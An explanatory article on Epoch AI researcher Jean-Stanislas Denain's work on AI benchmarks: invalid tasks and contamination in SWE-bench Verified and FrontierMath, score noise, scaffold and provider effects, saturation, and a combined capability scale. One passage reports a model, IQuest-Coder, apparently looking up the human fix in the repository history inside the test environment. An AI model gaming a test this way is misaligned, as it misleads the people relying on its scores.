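# Jean-Stanislas Denain on benchmark saturation and what AI benchmarks measure

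## Who is Jean-Stanislas Denain, and what is an AI benchmark?

Jean-Stanislas Denain is a senior researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that studies progress in artificial intelligence, where he leads the Insights team. In June 2025, when he and Florian Brand published a review of a prominent coding test with Epoch, he was a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley. He worked there mainly on the interpretability of neural networks (finding out what a trained network is computing) and on their robustness (whether their behaviour holds up when the inputs change). At Epoch he also writes about subjects other than benchmarks. Epoch AI's list of his recent work, which covers February to July 2026, includes pieces on the cost of running AI models, how fast factories could produce robots, and the job advertisements of Chinese AI companies. Nine of the ten items on the list have co-authors.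 His writing on benchmarks is also mostly co-written, so its arguments are not his alone.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. AI companies quote these scores when they release a model. Outside groups rerun many of the tests, and Epoch AI's benchmarking hub collects both kinds of results. Much of the public argument about how fast AI is improving relies on these scores. Denain and his co-authors have mostly studied what the tasks contain, how much of a score comes from something other than the model, and what to do once a test has become too easy.

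### GPQA-Diamond and SWE-bench Verified

GPQA-Diamond is a simple benchmark of 198 graduate-level science questions, each with four possible answers. To run it, an evaluator puts each question and its answers into a template (a short instruction to the model) and sends the result to the model. In one common template, from OpenAI, the instruction is to think step by step and finish with a line giving the letter of the answer. A small program then searches the reply for that letter and checks it against the key. Epoch AI points out in the newsletter post *Why benchmarking is hard* that the questions and answers are the same everywhere, but evaluators write their own templates and choose their own settings.

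Random guessing on four options would give 25%. Some models have nevertheless done worse than that. In Epoch's runs, two older models that anyone can download, Yi-34B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, averaged 15%, and a third, open-mistral-7b, averaged 13%. Epoch's explanation is poor formatting. If the reply doesn't present the answer in the required form, the model gets no points for the question, even if it picked the right option. So even on this very plain test the score mixes knowledge of science with the ability to follow an instruction about layout. (For current models the second part is rarely a problem.)

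SWE-bench Verified has a much more complex setup. Its 500 tasks come from twelve popular open-source Python projects, and each is based on a real episode on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Someone reported a problem (usually a bug), someone else wrote a fix, and the project's maintainers accepted it. The original SWE-bench, built in 2023, includes only episodes in which the fix also changed the project's tests, which are small programs that run parts of the code and check the results. OpenAI released the "Verified" subset in August 2024 with *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). For each candidate task, three people judged whether the report was clear, the tests were fair and a solution was possible. This screening removed more than two-thirds of the candidates.

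Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, set out what happens in a run. The model receives the project's code as it stood before the fix, together with the text of the report. It sees neither the human fix nor the tests that will decide its score. It has to find the fault and write a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The evaluator applies the patch and runs two groups of tests:

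- *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code because of the bug. They must start passing, which is the evidence that the patch solves the problem.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests already pass on the old code. They must keep passing, which is the evidence that the patch hasn't broken something else.

Suppose a function that reads durations mishandles negative hours. A fail-to-pass test would give it minus three hours and check the result, while a pass-to-pass test would give it plus three hours. A careless patch that made every duration negative would pass the first test but fail the second, so the task would count as unsolved.

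This is much more realistic than a quiz, and no human needs to grade anything. But the tests only catch problems that someone thought to check for. SWE-bench Verified also runs only the test files that the human fix changed, not all of the project's tests, and Brand and Denain cite work by Wang and colleagues, who found that some patches that had passed broke other parts of the code. Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 tasks, the ones it has validated on its own infrastructure.

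### What can distort a score

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer distinguishes them. Models improve so quickly that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their release. Epoch AI, in a post on the decline of the classic benchmarks, calls GPQA "clearly saturated" after a remarkably long useful life. Benchmarks also fail to distinguish models at the bottom of the scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the example of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on it, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable.

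The ceiling can be below 100% because some tasks are invalid. They are wrong, ambiguous or impossible, so a correct answer can fail or a wrong one can pass. Brand and Denain give an example from SWE-bench Verified in which the bug report mentions only negative hours, but the tests also check negative minutes. A programmer who fixed exactly what the report described would fail. They were deliberately strict in counting this as an error, and one could argue that a good programmer would have thought of minutes too. Epoch AI gives the error rate of the first version of FrontierMath as 43% in Tiers 1 to 3 and 40% in Tier 4. On Tiers 1 to 3, a model that solved every valid problem and failed every invalid one would have scored 57%, which would have wrongly suggested that it had much room to improve.

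Contamination, by contrast, raises scores. A benchmark is contaminated when its tasks or answers appear in a model's training data, which allows the model to recall a solution it was supposed to work out. SWE-bench Verified is again an example. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped to create the benchmark, described it as "increasingly contaminated" in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The risk existed from the start because the reports and fixes are public and AI developers commonly train on public code.

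It is harder to establish how much contamination inflates a score than whether it exists. A model may have trained on a project's code without memorising any particular fix. Invalid tasks can provide a clue. If a model handles negative minutes exactly as the hidden tests require, even though the report never mentioned them, it may have seen the human fix before, or it may just have been thorough. Evaluators also try to prevent leaks. Epoch publishes logs of most of its test runs, but visitors have to solve a CAPTCHA to read them, which keeps out the bots that gather training data. For FrontierMath, it shows only the models' work on ten public questions.

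Another complication applies only to tests like SWE-bench Verified, where the model has to search through files, edit them and try things out. A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it prompts and tools and lets it act in several steps. SWE-Agent, for example, provides a viewer that shows 100 lines of a file at a time, an editor that checks the code for mistakes, and a command for searching a directory. mini-SWE-agent, which the benchmark's makers use on SWE-bench's own site to compare models on equal terms, provides only a command line and a simple loop. A score on SWE-bench Verified therefore measures a model and a scaffold together, and two published scores for the same model may differ because one scaffold had better tools.

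Finally, scores include noise, which is variation that comes from chance rather than from a difference in ability. Epoch ran gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, on GPQA-Diamond with different templates and settings and got average scores from 74% to 80%. The differences weren't statistically significant, and scores varied over about the same range when nothing in the set-up changed.

A rough calculation shows why. With 198 questions, each one is worth about half a percentage point. If a model had a 77% chance of getting any given question right, independently of the others, the standard deviation of its score would be

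$$\sqrt{\frac{0.77 \times 0.23}{198}} \approx 0.03,$$

or three percentage points. Scores of 74% and 80% are each one standard deviation from the middle, so a gap of that size between two runs is unremarkable. (The real spread between runs should be somewhat smaller than this, because there are questions a model nearly always gets right and others it nearly always gets wrong.) Epoch's remedy on its hub is repetition. It runs most models 16 times on GPQA-Diamond and plots the average with a band of one standard error on either side. Repetition evens out the luck of a single run, but it can't do anything about the luck involved in which 198 questions ended up in the test. A lead of one or two points on GPQA-Diamond is thus weak evidence that one model knows more science than another.

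### Denain's writings on benchmarks

Four pieces with Denain's name on them deal with these problems or with what to measure instead. In order of date:

- **June 2025.** Denain wrote the review of SWE-bench Verified with Florian Brand, a doctoral student at Trier University who works on the evaluation of language models. Brand and Denain wanted to know which programming skills a high score is evidence for, and their answer was a narrow one: mostly small, well-described bug fixes in familiar code.
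- **December 2025.** *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has five authors: Anson Ho, Denain and David Atanasov of Epoch, and Samuel Albanie and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind. Their question was how to compare models that never took the same test, over a longer period than any single benchmark lasts. They combined the results of many benchmarks into one scale, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch's regularly updated measure of model ability, applies the same approach.
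- **April 2026.** Denain and Alexander Barry investigated whether progress has recently sped up, in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). They found strong evidence that it had on three of the four measures they examined.
- **June 2026.** With Joe Kwon, who researches catastrophic risks from AI, and Anson Ho, Denain wrote Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations down into tasks. The three authors asked what a similar list would look like for AI research itself, and how much of the work on it AI can already do.

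Google DeepMind funded the Rosetta Stone paper and employs two of its authors, and DeepMind's Gemini models are among those the method ranks. Ho and colleagues disclose the funding and have published their code, so anyone who suspects bias could rerun the analysis with different benchmarks.

*Why benchmarking is hard* explains why two evaluators can run the same model on the same benchmark and report different scores. The reasons include differences in the scaffold and in the model provider (the company whose servers run the model during the test).

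Epoch published the SWE-bench Verified review and the study of acceleration as reports, and the Rosetta Stone as a paper. *Why benchmarking is hard* and the O\*NET proposal appeared in *Gradient Updates*, Epoch AI's weekly newsletter of shorter and more opinionated commentary. Its posts give their authors' views, which Epoch as an institute does not necessarily endorse. This caveat applies especially to the O\*NET proposal, because Denain, Kwon and Ho scored each research task from 0 to 5 for how far they think current AI automates it, and they call those ratings "quite subjective".

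## How far can a single benchmark score be trusted?

### Invalid tasks

Brand and Denain reviewed SWE-bench Verified in June 2025 and estimated that 5% to 10% of its tasks were invalid, which they called relatively low. They found 85 of the 500 tasks that none of the top five systems on the leaderboard (each a model with its scaffold) had solved. Invalid tasks should be common in that group, because correct answers fail them. Brand and Denain inspected 40 of the 85 by hand, looking for unclear bug reports and overly restrictive tests, and judged 14 invalid. In one case, the bug report suggests a particular kind of warning, which the human fix didn't use. In another, it mentions a set of tests that the model never receives.

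Fourteen out of 40 is 35%. If that rate holds for all 85 unsolved tasks, the share of the whole benchmark is

$$\frac{0.35 \times 85}{500} \approx 6\%.$$

(Their text has 80 instead of 85 here, but the rounded result is the same.) If the rate also holds for tasks that only one or two of the five systems solved, the total rises to 10%. That assumption is weaker, since a task that some system has solved is presumably less likely to be broken. Brand and Denain chose their strict standard to get an upper bound, and they think a looser one would give a figure closer to 5%.

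OpenAI's audit of February 2026 produced a higher figure. OpenAI picked 138 tasks, or 27.6% of the benchmark, that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team re-checked whatever they flagged. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark. In 49 of these, the tests require a detail that the report doesn't mention. One such task comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a programmer who solves the problem but gives the function another name will fail. In another 26, the tests check for extra behaviour. For example, one report describes a single bug, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.

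The two estimates differ mainly because OpenAI's reviewers rejected 59% of the tasks they inspected, while Brand and Denain rejected 35%. The pools of suspect tasks were almost the same size. A 10% error rate means 50 invalid tasks, which at a 35% rejection rate requires a pool of about 143, compared with OpenAI's 138 (though not necessarily the same tasks). Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference in rejection rates, because the standard error on Brand and Denain's 14 out of 40 is only about 7.5 percentage points. Requirements that a fix use a particular name, like the one in the pylint task, are easy to overlook, and six engineers per task will probably notice more of them than two researchers. OpenAI's reviewers also had 64 attempts at each task to look at, so they had more chances to see a reasonable fix fail. It is hard to explain the gap further because OpenAI did not publish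 its verdicts on individual tasks, an omission Ganhotra (2026) criticises in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*.

If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no model could score above about 84%. Vals AI (2026), which runs benchmarks independently of the developers, listed 16 models above that score on its SWE-bench Verified leaderboard by 1 September 2026. It has stopped running the test on new models because the test is saturated. Claude Opus 5 led with 97.0%, which means it failed 15 tasks. Even if all 15 were among OpenAI's 82, it must have passed at least 67 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible.

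A user of the forum Hacker News had noticed the conflict earlier, in April 2026. The user did a similar sum for a model that had scored about 94%, and asked whether the audit was unrepresentative or the score was suspect. One possible explanation is that the reviewers were too harsh on some tasks. A very capable model may also guess the function name a project's maintainers would choose, by studying the conventions in the surrounding code. Or it may remember the answer. OpenAI has some evidence of this, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the report doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

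Memorization probably explains much of the later scores too, although better guessing would produce the same results. In either case, the top 16 points on this benchmark are poor evidence of the ability to fix a bug from its description. A rise from 85% to 97% is therefore mostly uninformative, although a rise from 40% to 80% is still informative.

Epoch AI had a similar experience with its own benchmark, FrontierMath. Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. When Epoch AI later published *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. Then in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page.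 Epoch AI released the corrected version on 12 June. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page, the final figure was 42% of problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, which left 338.

When models had solved 57% of the problems, Epoch assumed a 10% error rate and concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for current models. But the unsolved 43% was close to the share of problems later found to contain errors, so wrong answer keys may explain much of what looked like a limit on the models.

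OpenAI also withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, five months after making it, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Engineers judged 249 of these broken, while researchers working with AI agents counted 200, and OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% of the public tasks. Some of these faults raise scores, because the tests are so lenient that an incomplete fix can pass, so the estimate does not imply a ceiling of 70%.

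The share of faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified is more likely to be above Brand and Denain's estimate of 5–10% than within it. Their estimate was reasonable for a sample of 40 tasks, but larger audits since then have found rates of 16%, 30% and 42% on three different benchmarks. In small samples like theirs, a faulty task also counts as valid if nobody notices the fault.

### Contamination

Brand and Denain rated the risk of contamination as high. The code is public, the set of tasks has not changed since October 2023, and half of the bug reports date from 2020 or earlier. Anyone can download ready-made datasets of GitHub reports and fixes, so they considered it safe to assume that all current and future models are trained on the relevant code. They had little direct evidence that this raised scores. They also cited a contrary result from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multimodal, where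 a model did better on problems from after its training cutoff. They gave it little weight because the sample was small and the later problems may have been easier.

A separate dispute concerns bug reports that contain the answer. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined patches that GPT-4 wrote with the SWE-Agent scaffold and that passed the tests. For 37 of the 112 passing patches on SWE-bench Verified (33%), the report or the discussion below it contained the fix, which they call "solution leak". Another 25 patches were wrong or incomplete but passed because the tests were weak. Excluding both groups would have lowered GPT-4's score from 22.4% to 10.0%.

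Brand and Denain disagree that suggested fixes in bug reports are a flaw. Real reports often contain them, and many projects ask for them in their templates, so removing them would make the test less realistic. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the opposing case that a leaked solution changes the task if the score is supposed to show that a model can infer a fix from an ordinary bug report.

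The disagreement is largely about what someone wants to learn from the score. A manager who wants to know how many incoming reports an AI system could handle should keep the suggested fixes in, since her users will include them too, but someone testing whether a model can diagnose a fault should remove them. The 33% may also be too high for SWE-bench Verified as evaluators normally run it, because Aleithan and colleagues treated the discussion below a report as part of what the model sees. In the set-up Brand and Denain describe, the model sees only the report's title and body.

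OpenAI's audit provided much stronger evidence that models had memorised answers. For every task, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 was given the human fix and had up to 15 turns to get each model to reproduce any task details it had memorised. A judge model graded how much task-specific detail each one produced, and in the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer. Given a task's identifier and a fragment of its description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that the human programmer had added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix for another task.

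This shows that all three models had seen at least some of the tasks, but not how many points they gained from it. OpenAI published examples but no count of the affected tasks, and a model that can recite a fix might have been able to work it out anyway. OpenAI also reports that models which had seen a task were more likely to solve it, because they knew details that the tests require but the task description omits. Contamination therefore offsets some of the points lost to invalid tasks, which makes the total score harder to interpret. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI concluded that further gains would increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark in training, stopped reporting the score and asked other developers to do the same.

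Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on a hub page that still gives the old 5–10% error estimate. In October 2026 Epoch launched Benchmark Reviews, an initiative for auditing benchmarks, which Stewart (2026) describes in *The Epoch Brief* as a consistent source of information on their quality. The label and the estimate could both be right, because a benchmark with only 7% of its tasks invalid still can't rank models whose scores lie within a few points of the ceiling, and the estimate doesn't cover contamination.

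### Why two runs of the same test disagree

Two evaluators could publish different scores for the same model even if every task were valid and no model had seen any of them. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes where these differences can arise.

Prompts are the most visible difference, but for current models on simple tests they matter little. Besides wording their templates differently, popular software packages for running GPQA-Diamond disagree on temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness there is in a model's choice of words: the default is 0 in one package, 0.5 in two others and 1 in a fourth. Epoch's average scores of 74% to 80% for gpt-oss came from varying these choices. With a standard error of about 3 points on each run, the errors in the difference between two runs combine to

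$$\sqrt{3^2 + 3^2} \approx 4.2 \text{ points},$$

so a gap of 6 points is about 1.4 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in six. It would take more than 8 points to pass the usual 5% test of significance. Besides, 74% and 80% were the lowest and highest results from several settings, and the extremes of a group naturally lie further apart than two results picked at random.

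Scaffolds make a much larger difference on tests where the model has to act in several steps. According to Epoch, switching the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified changes the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Brand and Denain had collected three earlier examples, and Vals AI's leaderboard offers a recent one:

| Model | Lower score | Higher score | Source |
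|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 62.3% (without a custom scaffold) | 70.2% (custom scaffold) | Brand and Denain |
| GPT-4o | 23% (SWE-Agent) | 33.2% (Agentless) | Brand and Denain |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33% (Epoch's tools) | 57.6% (Agentless, reported by DeepSeek) | Brand and Denain |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% (Factory) | 82.6% (mini-SWE-agent) | Vals AI |

Such gaps arise partly because models in Epoch's 2025 runs often failed to use the tools correctly, which ended the attempt. Developers also train their models more for some scaffolds than others. Some scaffolds generate several patches and submit the best one, which costs more and differs from what a user gets from a single request. More elaborate software doesn't always help, though. GPT-5.5 did best with mini-SWE-agent, the plainest option, and scored only 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding product.

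Epoch advises using one standard scaffold to compare models, and using the leading commercial products to find out the best performance possible. When Epoch upgraded its own scaffold, environments and token limits (which cap how much text a model may read and write) in February 2026, scores rose so much that its main graph now leaves out the older results.

The test environment can also expose the answers. *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, an article on the news site The Decoder, describes how IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. The test environment apparently contained each project's full history, including changes made after the bug report, and the model looked up the human fix there. To prevent this, Epoch deletes the later history and blocks network access.

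On some tests, the evaluator must also choose a second language model. This model grades the answers in SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, and plays the customer in tau-bench, which tests customer-service agents. Choosing a different one can noticeably change the scores.

A model's score also depends on the provider, because many companies may offer the same open model. Epoch ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, kept everything else the same and averaged four runs. Every model's score varied by provider. In the most extreme case, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with two providers and below 40% with two others, according to The Decoder's reading of Epoch's chart.

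Provider faults lowered the scores; the model hadn't become worse at science. Some providers returned empty replies or cut them off before the answer. Others refused requests because too many had arrived at once, or allowed shorter replies than they advertised. With one provider, the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason never reached the model, so low, medium and high effort all performed alike. Epoch retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. That is a sensible way to measure provider faults, but it makes the spread in scores larger than on Epoch's hub, where evaluators normally fix such errors before publishing a score.

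Epoch says the choice of scaffold "has the single biggest impact on the overall performance", and later calls the provider "the biggest factor of variance in evaluation results". Taken literally, these claims contradict each other, but they fit different settings. The scaffold matters most on multi-step tests like SWE-bench Verified when the connection to the model is reliable, as it usually is when the developer runs the model itself. The provider matters most for open models, especially in the first weeks after release, and can ruin a score even on a multiple-choice test with almost no scaffold. An evaluator testing a new open model on a multi-step test has to worry about both. Epoch varied the provider and the scaffold separately, so its results don't show which matters more in that case.

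### Do developers inflate their scores?

With so many choices, a developer could try several set-ups and publish the best result. Epoch AI looked for signs of this on GPQA-Diamond by comparing published scores with its own for eight leading models, one per company. None of the differences was statistically significant. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5 and Epoch measured 84.5%. Meta's published score for Llama 4 Maverick was 2.8 points higher than Epoch's, the largest such excess.

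This is good evidence against gross exaggeration. It can't rule out slight inflation, because Epoch's standard errors were 2 to 3 points and a single inflated score would have to be off by 4 to 6 points to stand out. Six of the eight published scores were slightly higher than Epoch's. The comparison also covers only a simple test that gives developers little freedom in how they run it. When scaffolds are involved, results can differ widely without anyone reporting a false number. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek reported 57.6% and Epoch reported 33%. Agreement between two evaluators is also no evidence against contamination, which would raise both scores.

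In an article accepted for publication by *Communications of the ACM*, Ganhotra is more worried about what developers leave out. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it reported the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro even though it noted that labs had seen evidence of memorisation on that benchmark. It also reported 73.1% on an internal coding test that nobody outside the company can inspect. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail showing how people reviewed the tasks, what unstated requirements the tests contain, and what the organisers did about leaks. Where part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, he would publish a second score for that part. On SWE-bench Verified, that would be easy if OpenAI released its list of the 82 faulty tasks.

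## How can progress be measured when benchmarks saturate?

### How fast benchmarks saturate

When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Errors in the original version explain little of the rise, because even if only 60% of its problems were valid, the first score would have been about 8% of the valid ones. Tier 4 lasted 14 months, near the short end of the one to three years that Epoch AI says benchmarks usually last.

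Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to find out why some benchmarks last longer than others. They recorded 14 properties of 60 text-only benchmarks and gave each benchmark a saturation index based on its five best models:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{standard error of the difference}}$$

Here $s_1$ is the best score and $s_5$ the fifth best. If the five models are almost tied, $R$ is close to 0 and the index is close to 1. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, with an index of 0.7 or more. On those 29, the top five scores lay within about 0.6 standard errors of each other.

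That count depends heavily on how one calculates the standard error. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treated a test with $n$ questions as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$. Suppose the best model scores 94% and the fifth best 90% on a test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond. Their method gives a standard error of 10 points and an index of 0.86, which makes the test highly saturated. Using all 198 questions gives a standard error of 2.7 points and an index of 0.11, which doesn't. In their own check, using the full number of questions put more than 80% of the benchmarks in a different category, so the "nearly half" figure isn't solid. Their ranking of the benchmarks is fairly solid, because it changed much less (the rank correlation was 0.92). The index also doesn't require high scores, so a test on which the top five models tied at 20% would count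 as saturated.

The evidence on causes is mixed:

- **Age.** Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old. The trend wasn't statistically significant.
- **Size.** Larger tests were less saturated. This is partly true by construction, since more questions mean a smaller standard error and hence a lower index.
- **Expert curation.** Benchmarks that experts had put together were less saturated than others of similar age. But the crowdsourced benchmarks in the sample were older on average, which makes the two effects hard to separate.
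- **Hidden test data.** Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, but only four of the 60 were private.

Four is too few to settle much, but the result is plausible. A model that has really improved will also do well on questions it has never seen. FrontierMath is expert-written and almost entirely private, yet its Tier 4 still saturated quickly.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

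If every test covers only a short stretch of progress, one option is to join the stretches together. Ho and colleagues do this by giving each model a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D_b$ on the same scale. They then assume that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

$\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ reflects how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small gain in capability takes models from failing most of them to solving most of them.

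With a slope of 1, a model's score rises from 50% to 73% when its capability goes from equal to the benchmark's difficulty to 1 point above it. Going from 3 to 4 points above raises the score only from 95% to 98%. The two capability gains are equal, but the second would be easy to miss among the noise and invalid tasks.

Two models that took different tests can be compared through a third model that took both. Suppose all slopes are 1 and an easy test has difficulty 0. An old model took only the easy test and scored 50%, so its capability is 0. A second model scored 88% on the easy test, so its capability is 2. It scored 27% on a hard test, which puts it 1 unit below that test's difficulty, so the hard test has difficulty 3. A new model took only the hard test and scored 73%, which puts its capability at 4, or 4 units above the old model's.

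The real data contain 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores are missing. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because they overlap too little with the rest. A computer then takes a few seconds to adjust all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones (by least squares, with a mild penalty on large values). Many solutions fit equally well, because the predicted scores stay the same if one adds a constant to every capability and difficulty, or stretches the whole scale and flattens the slopes to match. To pick one solution, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

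The formula uses no dates or information about computing power, so a steady rise over time is a finding rather than an assumption. It assumes that one number can describe a model and that every benchmark follows an S-curve of the same basic shape. The data also mix Epoch's runs with outside results that used different scaffolds.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) stretches this scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's published scores on three mathematics tests show how one benchmark replaces another as models saturate the easier ones. GSM8K contains school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME imitates a competition for strong high-school students, and the FrontierMath column covers Tiers 1–3 before the correction.

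| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 98 | 17% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | – | 7% | 1% |
| o3 (high) | 144 | – | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 150 | – | 91% | 27% |

### What Ho and colleagues used the scale for

They first found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If that trend continues, the best models will reach about 4.4 units by October 2028.

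To interpret such a number, they related it to the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Capability predicted the logarithm of the time horizon well ($R^2$ = 0.85, against 0.75 for GPQA-Diamond scores alone). A capability of 4.4 units corresponds to a time horizon of about 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Ho and colleagues call the forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend. The same method would have slightly underestimated progress if used in September 2024, just before reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) became common.

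Their next application was to estimate how fast training methods improve. They assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model:

$$C_m = k \log F_m + b$$

$F_m$ is the compute and $b$ stands for the quality of the methods. The slope $k$ comes from three families of Llama models, because the models in each family share one training recipe and differ mainly in compute. With an average $k$ of 0.168 and a rise in $b$ of 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of

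$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

each year. But the three families give very different values of $k$, and the plausible range runs from no improvement at all to a factor of 50. I wouldn't put much weight on the 6.

Finally, they tested whether the scale could be used to detect a sudden speed-up, as might happen if AI began to automate AI research. In simulated data with moderate noise, their procedure detected a doubling in the pace within two to three months. It also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no speed-up, so they recommend using it only to prompt further investigation.

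### Has progress sped up?

On the real data, the same procedure finds a bend in April 2024. The pace rises from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95, just short of the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, which is not Denain's work, reports a similar result on the ECI, with 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 after. The 90% interval for the speed-up is wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 times. One unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 ECI points, so the two sets of slopes nearly match. But they come from largely the same data, so the second result adds little independent support.

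Epoch links the speed-up to reasoning models, but the 90% interval for the bend ends in August 2024, and the first of these models, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out that September. A likely reason for the early date is that this analysis forces the two lines to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump, two connected lines can only approximate it by bending earlier.

Denain and Barry dropped that restriction in their April 2026 report for Epoch AI. They fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, to the earlier part of the data. Then they checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. They did this for four metrics:

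- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index they built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index they built from WeirdML V2, which asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual problems

The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Denain and Barry don't claim to know the exact growth rate. They also point out that developers changed several things within a few months, including how much they used reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful answers.

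A single straight line fitted the WeirdML data best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training hasn't focused on. But only about a year of the data predates reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone unnoticed. The three metrics that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Denain and Barry warn that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

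METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. That baseline period starts almost exactly at Epoch's bend, so this would be a second doubling of the pace. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. The estimate covers one company, and outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, it counts against a prediction in the forum post *METR Time Horizons now 10x/year* that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending.

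### Does the scale have real units?

All these results compare one stretch of the scale with another, which only makes sense if a unit means the same amount of improvement everywhere. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that nobody has shown this. (Denain commented on a draft, which doesn't imply that he agrees.) Lewis compares the ECI to IQ. Someone with an IQ of 130 probably does better on most mental tests than someone with 115, but the gap in ability between them may not equal the gap between people with 100 and 85. Both gaps are 15 points because of the way psychologists construct the scale.

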